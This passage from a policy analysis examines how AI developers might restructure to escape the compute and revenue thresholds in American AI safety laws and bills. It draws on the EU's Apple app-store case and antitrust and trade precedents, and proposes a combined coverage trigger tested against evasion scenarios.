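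Apple's dispute with the Commission is the clearest test so far of the argument that one service is really several. In July 2023 Apple told the Commission that it ran five app stores, for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV, and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. It also said that its Safari web browser was three browsers on three kinds of device. The Commission treated the stores as one service and Safari as one browser, and designated both that September.

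Apple challenged the decision on the app stores in court but not the one on Safari. The EU General Court rejected the challenge on 8 July 2026 (*Judgment of the General Court*). Under the Act, services of the same type are separate only if consumers or businesses use them for different purposes. Apple showed that people used the five stores at different rates, downloaded different types of apps from them and saw different catalogues. The Court held that these differences did not matter, because on every device people used the store to get apps and developers used it to distribute them. The Commission had also noted that Apple applied much the same rules to developers in all five stores and sometimes described them as one service in its publications.

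The Court cited Article 13 as a reason to let the Commission consider every relevant factor, but it didn't need to find that Apple had tried to evade the Act. Apple probably hadn't, since all five stores opened before the Act existed. The case therefore shows how a definition can defeat an argument for counting services separately, but it gives little guidance on how the Commission would prove that a company had deliberately split a service.

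The definition can also favour the company. The Commission accepted that Apple's operating systems were separate services, and the Court saw no inconsistency, because the Act defines an operating system by the hardware or software it controls. The iPad's operating system was below the thresholds, so the Commission had to use a separate power to designate it on qualitative grounds, which it did in April 2024.

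AI laws have a similar problem in deciding what counts as one model. Suppose a developer trains separate models for coding, science and general conversation, using 6 × 10^25 operations for each, and sells them as a single chatbot that sends each question to the best-suited model. The total is 1.8 × 10^26, but the state laws count each model separately, so none passes the 10^26 threshold. A definition like the one in Apple's case would count all three together because customers use them as one service. That definition might be too broad, since three specialised models may be much less capable than one model trained with the combined compute. The developer could reasonably ask for a capability test before taking on any further duties.

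### What American AI laws and bills contain

The coverage tests in the California and New York laws have no general anti-avoidance rule. Both states count affiliates' revenue, and New York can also rely on its "acting in concert" wording. New York's new office might be able to adopt an anti-avoidance rule by regulation, as the FTC did with § 801.90, but a developer could argue that the office was widening a test the Legislature had set. California's Legislature would have to pass such a rule itself.

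SB 1047 contained a general anti-avoidance clause, but it concerned who pays for a violation rather than who is covered. The bill would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable, so that the state could collect the whole amount from any of them. A court would first have had to find that the companies had designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and that the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief.

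This clause would have helped against a developer that kept its models in a subsidiary with no money, but not against Linden Research. Linden Research's structure keeps it out of the large tier, and a company can't be liable for breaching duties it doesn't have. The word "unreasonably" would have protected ordinary subsidiaries, which companies often set up partly to limit their liability. But the bill didn't define "affiliated entities", so the state and the Linden companies could have disputed whether the companies were affiliated.

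The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no general anti-avoidance rule either. It combines affiliates' revenue and spending to decide which developers are large. The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders reach further, to a developer's successors and people acting in concert with it, and anyone who wilfully breaks one faces up to ten years in prison. The orders can apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue or spending, but a company escapes them if it never becomes one, for example because it and a partner each used too little compute.

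The July text also gives the Under Secretary little room to add an anti-avoidance rule later. The FTC wrote § 801.90 under a general power to make rules that carry out the purposes of the merger law. The House text instead lists the subjects for regulation, including safety frameworks, licences for outside verifiers, reporting procedures and increases in the thresholds. None of these clearly covers a company that structures itself to stay outside the Act. Congress could solve this by writing an anti-avoidance rule into the definitions, or by giving the Under Secretary a general power like the FTC's.

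### Purpose tests and effect tests

An effect test applies regardless of motive. For example, if a lab reorganises and the same people continue the same training on the same machines, the law could keep combining the old and new companies' figures for three years. The state could use staff lists and computing contracts to prove that the people and machines were the same. The test would also cover companies that reorganised for good reasons, such as a group that spun off its lab because investors wanted to own the two businesses separately.

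EU trade law offers a compromise. When foreign producers sell goods in the EU at unfairly low prices, the EU can impose extra charges on those imports, called anti-dumping duties. Producers sometimes respond by sending the goods through another country or altering them slightly so that they fall under a different customs code. The article on *Circumvention* in the EU's anti-dumping regulation lets the EU extend the duties to such imports. Its definition requires a change in the pattern of trade that comes from a practice with "insufficient due cause or economic justification" other than the duty (quoted in Coppo, 2023, in *TDI Yearly 2023*).

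An AI regulator could use the same approach. It would show that a developer's revenue or compute fell below a threshold after a reorganisation while the work continued, and the developer would then have to give an adequate commercial reason for reorganising. The regulator wouldn't need incriminating emails. But well-advised companies can nearly always find some commercial reason. The FTC's question about Toshiba would help, because a commercial benefit shouldn't count if the company could get it only by staying outside the law's scope.

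The choice between the tests depends on what happens to a company that the regulator wrongly includes. Suppose 20 developers reorganise over several years, and four of them do it to escape the law. A purpose test might catch only two of the four, because the other two left no evidence of their purpose. An effect test might catch all four, along with eight that reorganised for innocent reasons. That mistake is tolerable if the eight only have to publish safety frameworks, particularly as the test applies only to developers whose combined figures exceed the threshold. It would not be tolerable if they also owed $1 million for every day since they reorganised.

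A law could therefore use an effect test to decide which developers are covered from now on and a purpose test to decide which of them owe penalties for the past. An innocent developer would only have to start complying once the regulator told it that it was covered. A developer that had set out to escape the law would also owe penalties for the months it spent outside it. These penalties should be high enough that no developer could treat them as a fee, as Toshiba might have done.

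Developers should also be able to ask in advance whether a planned reorganisation would take them outside the law's scope. The FTC's staff already answer such questions informally for mergers, although the advice on special dividends shows that their answers can change. An AI regulator could promise to stand by its answer as long as the facts remained as the developer had described them. It would also learn about planned reorganisations from the developers who asked.

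## A combined trigger tested against evasion scenarios

Regulators should rarely have to use an anti-avoidance rule. Each case requires evidence and may end in court, so the ordinary parts of a trigger should cover the common evasion structures by themselves. The trigger below has seven parts and takes most of its numbers from existing laws and bills.

### Seven parts and what each one costs

The compute threshold stays at California's 10^26 operations, but a model's total also includes the compute used for its base model, private synthetic data, teacher models and abandoned versions, regardless of who did the work. Companies then gain nothing by splitting a run or hiding a teacher. One drawback is that a developer that trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils ten small models from it has eleven frontier models, most of them harmless. The developer could have a small model exempted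 by showing in a capability test that it isn't dangerous. A company that builds on another firm's model counts as a developer only if it adds at least 10^25 operations itself, so a day of fine-tuning doesn't bring a start-up under the rules.

A frontier developer counts as large, and owes the heavier duties, if it earns more than $500 million in revenue over 12 months or spends at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months. Revenue includes whatever customers pay for access to its models, no matter who collects the money, and spending includes licence fees for models and payments in shares. Alder, Birch and Cedar would all count as large. Cedar, the retailer, would have to write a safety framework although it earns nothing from AI.

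The law adds up these figures across the group. It presumes that a 25 percent voting stake gives control, treats companies that follow a common plan as one, and counts a former owner's figures for three years after a spin-off. This burdens independent labs with one rich backer, which have to disclose their contracts to show that the backer doesn't control them.

Developers recalculate both totals on the first of each month, so a developer close to a threshold could move in and out of the large tier several times a year. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives a developer 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor after it "first" qualifies as large. The word "first" prevents the developer from claiming another 90 days each time it returns to the tier.

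The heavier duties also apply to a company that meets either money test if it offers a frontier model to outside users, substantially modifies one or received one under a private licence. Two companies may then have duties for the same model and will need to exchange test results and incident records.

The regulator can designate a developer or operator that does not meet the numerical thresholds, but only if a capability test shows that its model could contribute to a catastrophe. It must decide within 40 working days, and the duties apply from the date of the decision, even during an appeal. To help the regulator find such cases, every developer of a model above 10^25 operations reports each year on its spending, its main backers and any weights it has received or delivered. The drawback is that no developer of a very capable model can be certain that it is exempt.

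The effect of a reorganisation determines whether a company is still covered, and its purpose determines whether the company owes penalties for the past. Some companies that reorganised for good reasons will keep duties they would otherwise have lost.

### Six scenarios

Four of the scenarios use Linden Research and Elm, which appeared in earlier examples. Linden has spent more than $1 billion on AI in the past three years, and Elm has spent $300 million. Hazel and Maple are new. Hazel, a software company with $2 billion in revenue, buys the outputs of another lab's teacher model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and uses them to train a student model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Maple is on track for $510 million in revenue this year and $1.02 billion in AI spending over three years, and it moves $30 million of each from December to January.

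| Scenario | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Combined trigger | Combined trigger still fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder has almost no sales | Light duties | Light duties | Heavier duties | The lab trains its model on less than $1 billion in three years |
| Linden splits research from sales | Light duties, unless one company controls the other | Heavier duties once licence fees pass $50 million | Heavier duties | The sales company sells the model as part of a larger product |
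| Elm hires Alder's team and starts a run of 1.5 × 10^26 | Heavier duties | Light duties until its AI spending reaches $1 billion | Heavier duties | The team's know-how lets Elm stay below 10^26 |
| Elm runs Alder's licensed model unchanged | None | None | Heavier duties | Elm downloads published weights and uses them only in-house |
| Hazel distils another lab's model | None | None | Heavier duties | Hazel's own run is below 10^25, or the teacher is free to download |
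| Maple moves sales and spending past the year end | Heavier duties a year late | Heavier duties a month late | Heavier duties a month late | The one-month delay remains |

The July FRONTIER text does better than SB 53 against the Linden split. Its revenue floor is low enough that Linden Research's licence fees of $40 million a year exceed it after about fifteen months, and the spending stays with the company that does the training. The text also works well against Maple because it counts money a company has "paid or incurred". Paying a bill late wouldn't help Maple, which would have to delay the work or the delivery instead.

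Product bundling is the hardest of the remaining gaps to close with a definition. If Linden Sales puts the model into an office software package that costs $40 a month, no invoice shows how much of that pays for the model. Counting the whole package would make almost any software company that bundles a model look large, and counting nothing would exempt Linden Research. The regulator could require an estimate based on the price of the same package without the model, if the company sells one.

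Designation could cover most of the other gaps, but only if the regulator learns of them. Elm's in-house use of a downloaded model would not appear in any report, nor would Hazel's student model if Hazel trained it with 9 × 10^24 operations. The second gap exists because the 10^25 minimum protects small firms. Without it, the law would cover Hazel, but also every start-up that trains a small model on a licensed one.

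The combined trigger also misses specialised models, because a "foundation model" must have broad training data. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly out of concern that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, but the law he signed a year later has no provision for them. A designation power that isn't limited to foundation models would at least let a regulator act on a dangerous biology model.

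### What a wide net costs small firms

At the chip rental price of $1.78 an hour used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million. A start-up with one good funding round can afford that, so many of the companies filing the yearly report will be small. Covering so many companies is defensible only if the duties are very light. Suppose 60 companies file, 50 of them pose no catastrophic risk, and each report takes $20,000 of staff time. Those 50 would spend $1 million a year in total, compared with $250 million if they had to carry the heavier duties at $5 million each.

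The broad count creates a second burden, since a start-up that licenses a base model has to know how many operations went into it, and the supplier may regard that number as a trade secret. The supplier could give the number directly to the regulator, so that the start-up would learn only whether its model was above the threshold.

The control presumption could make it harder for small labs to raise money. An investor that is already subject to the heavier duties loses little by taking 30 percent of a lab, but a large company with no AI business might stop at 24 percent to keep its revenue out of the lab's total. The lab would then raise less money, or raise it from more investors. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by letting a lab ask for a ruling on control before it accepts the investment.

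Unclear wording may burden small firms more than the paperwork does. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, warns that companies unsure of a definition may comply needlessly out of caution, or fail to comply by accident and face punishment. A large developer can pay lawyers to reduce that uncertainty, but a company with twenty employees may avoid activity that might be regulated. SB 53's simpler test has a real advantage here, because every extra part of the combined trigger adds wording that companies could misread.

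The paper also describes a way to release companies from the rules. Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act, a company needs a licence to make a chemical that isn't on the government's list of known substances. An AI law could work similarly, removing a class of models from the "frontier" category once the regulator understood its risks. Otherwise, as 10^26 operations come within a small firm's budget, the law will eventually cover many models that experts have studied for years. The regulator would need a fixed procedure for deciding when it knew enough, because companies would press it to decide early.

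### Who may change the numbers

All these thresholds will need revision. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, that amount will fall by a factor of about two and a half in one year and more than six in two years.

The European Commission has the most discretion to update its trigger. It can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a law it adopts itself that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. It can also add benchmarks and indicators as technology changes.

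California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions. From January 2027 it must report every year on whether to update them, after consulting academics, companies and open-source developers and reviewing rules elsewhere. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department can propose replacing compute or revenue with criteria based on what a model can do. The companies that opposed SB 53 can then oppose any bill that adopts the department's advice.

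The July FRONTIER text lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. An official who found that dangerous models now needed only a sixth of the compute could only say so in that document. One reason for the limit may be that a future official could otherwise extend the law to thousands of small firms. Capping the size of each change would address that risk. If a regulator could move the compute threshold by up to a factor of three a year, in either direction, it could keep pace with algorithmic progress but couldn't suddenly rewrite the law's scope.

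Updating a trigger's threshold may not be enough, because the metric itself can become obsolete. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Later the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after his veto drew a similar conclusion for AI and advised lawmakers to provide a way to "change the metrics altogether".

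An early draft of SB 1047, from May 2024, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test would have widened the definition as algorithms improved, without a new vote. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the second test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which narrowed the definition as computing became cheaper.

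### How far American courts would let a regulator go

The Institute for Law and AI's paper explains why a federal regulator may struggle to update a definition even when everyone agrees it is out of date. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice, called *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

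The paper illustrates the change with electric motors. A federal law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" and defined the term loosely. In 2010 the department decided the term covered motors up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a court would compare the two readings and choose the one that better fit the statute, and the department could easily lose.

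An agency's definition is much safer from legal challenge when Congress has expressly told the agency to define the term. The July FRONTIER text requires the Under Secretary to set criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial", so a regulation defining that term should survive. It contains no such instruction for "affiliate" or "gross revenues". A regulation that made Oak an affiliate of Linden Research because of its 49 percent stake would survive only if it fit the ordinary meaning of the statute.

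Courts also look for clear authorisation before accepting that an agency can decide a question of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied this "major questions" doctrine in 2022 to strike down a rule on power plant emissions. In the paper's hypothetical, a law lets the Commerce Department define frontier models for a licensing scheme. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test when a new kind of AI needs little compute. A court inclined against regulation could hold that Congress never clearly approved such a broad licensing scheme, even though the law allowed the department to update its definition.

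This matters for the combined trigger because its designation power depends on a capability test. Congress would have to write that test, the operator duty and the anti-avoidance rule into the statute, rather than leave the regulator to add them when a loophole appeared.

A very broad grant of power to the regulator could violate the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing over its power to make laws. Congress now need only give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some commentators expect a stricter test. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. The combined trigger would have a good chance of surviving a stricter test if Congress set the starting numbers, listed the grounds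 for designation and capped how far the regulator could move each threshold. A list of permitted measures, such as compute, spending and results on named kinds of capability test, would give the regulator more flexibility than a single number and be easier to defend in court than an open-ended power.

Rulemaking is slow even when an agency's power to act is clear. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, respond to them and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. The process can last several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If a new compute threshold took 18 months, the compute needed for the same ability would have fallen fourfold by then. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did with the 30-day wait for its October 2023 chip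 export rule, and Congress can set a deadline for the final rule. The July FRONTIER text instead adds a delay of at least 180 days after publication. Such a delay is fair to developers when a change adds duties, but changes under this bill could only remove them.

These cases concern federal agencies. A challenge to a regulation from New York's new office would turn mainly on state law.

### How much evasion to expect

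Under the state laws, restructuring would rarely save a developer money. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on compliance, and a restructuring that takes it out of the large tier costs $15 million in legal fees and tax. The developer would need three years to recover the cost, and its founders might have to give up control of the lab. A developer willing to break the law could ignore its duties instead. California's maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, reduced from $10 million when legislators amended the bill. SB 1047's penalties would have been much larger, at up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones. For a $100 million training run, that is up to $10 million for the first offence and $30 million for each later one.

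Lawmakers who raise penalties without tightening the trigger will probably get fewer violations and more avoidance. Under the July FRONTIER text, each violation can cost $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, so no developer could afford to ignore its duties. But to a company that strongly objects to those duties, a $15 million restructuring to avoid them looks cheap by comparison.

The duties are also becoming heavier. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The government could block a release, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, and hold developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. If a new model would bring in $50 million a month, a three-month wait for the approval that the MONITOR Act requires would postpone $150 million of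 sales, ten times the cost of the restructuring in the example.

Supporters of the federal bill counter that it concerns few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Regulators, journalists and competitors already watch these companies closely, so a sudden division into two firms would attract attention. An exclusive computing contract or a side letter between a lab and its cloud supplier would be much harder to spot, because outsiders normally never see such agreements. The number of companies to watch will also grow if the forecast of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 is right.

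The leading developers have recently accepted limits that no law required. Anthropic supported SB 53. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that month to develop AI more slowly, and that OpenAI put the training of its strongest models on hold. At the end of the month, top AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. Companies that do this are unlikely to reorganise to avoid publishing a safety framework. But a company can withdraw a pledge, and these pledges are weak evidence of how firms a year behind the leaders would behave, since a delay or an audit would be relatively more expensive for them. The firms most likely to restructure are those with revenue or spending just above a threshold, since OpenAI and Anthropic are too large to get under one.

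Lobbying may also be cheaper than restructuring. While opponents were pressing for changes to SB 53, legislators dropped its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The higher threshold took a developer with $300 million in revenue out of the large tier, without the developer paying for a restructuring or taking any legal risk.

The clearest documented cases of companies working around a rule come from other fields, such as Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business and Nvidia's redesign of its chips for China. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether an AI developer had restructured to avoid a rule, because the state laws are new, developers below the trigger file no ownership statement, and companies can usually cite investor or tax reasons for a new structure. The combined trigger's yearly report would provide some of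 the missing evidence by showing regulators which developers changed their ownership or contracts shortly before crossing a threshold.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost at once. A company could use those months to spin off its lab or sell down its stake. Congress could stop companies from avoiding duties this way by applying the effect test to any reorganisation after the day the bill was introduced. Nobody would owe a penalty for reorganising before the law began, but the new structure wouldn't reduce anyone's duties afterwards.
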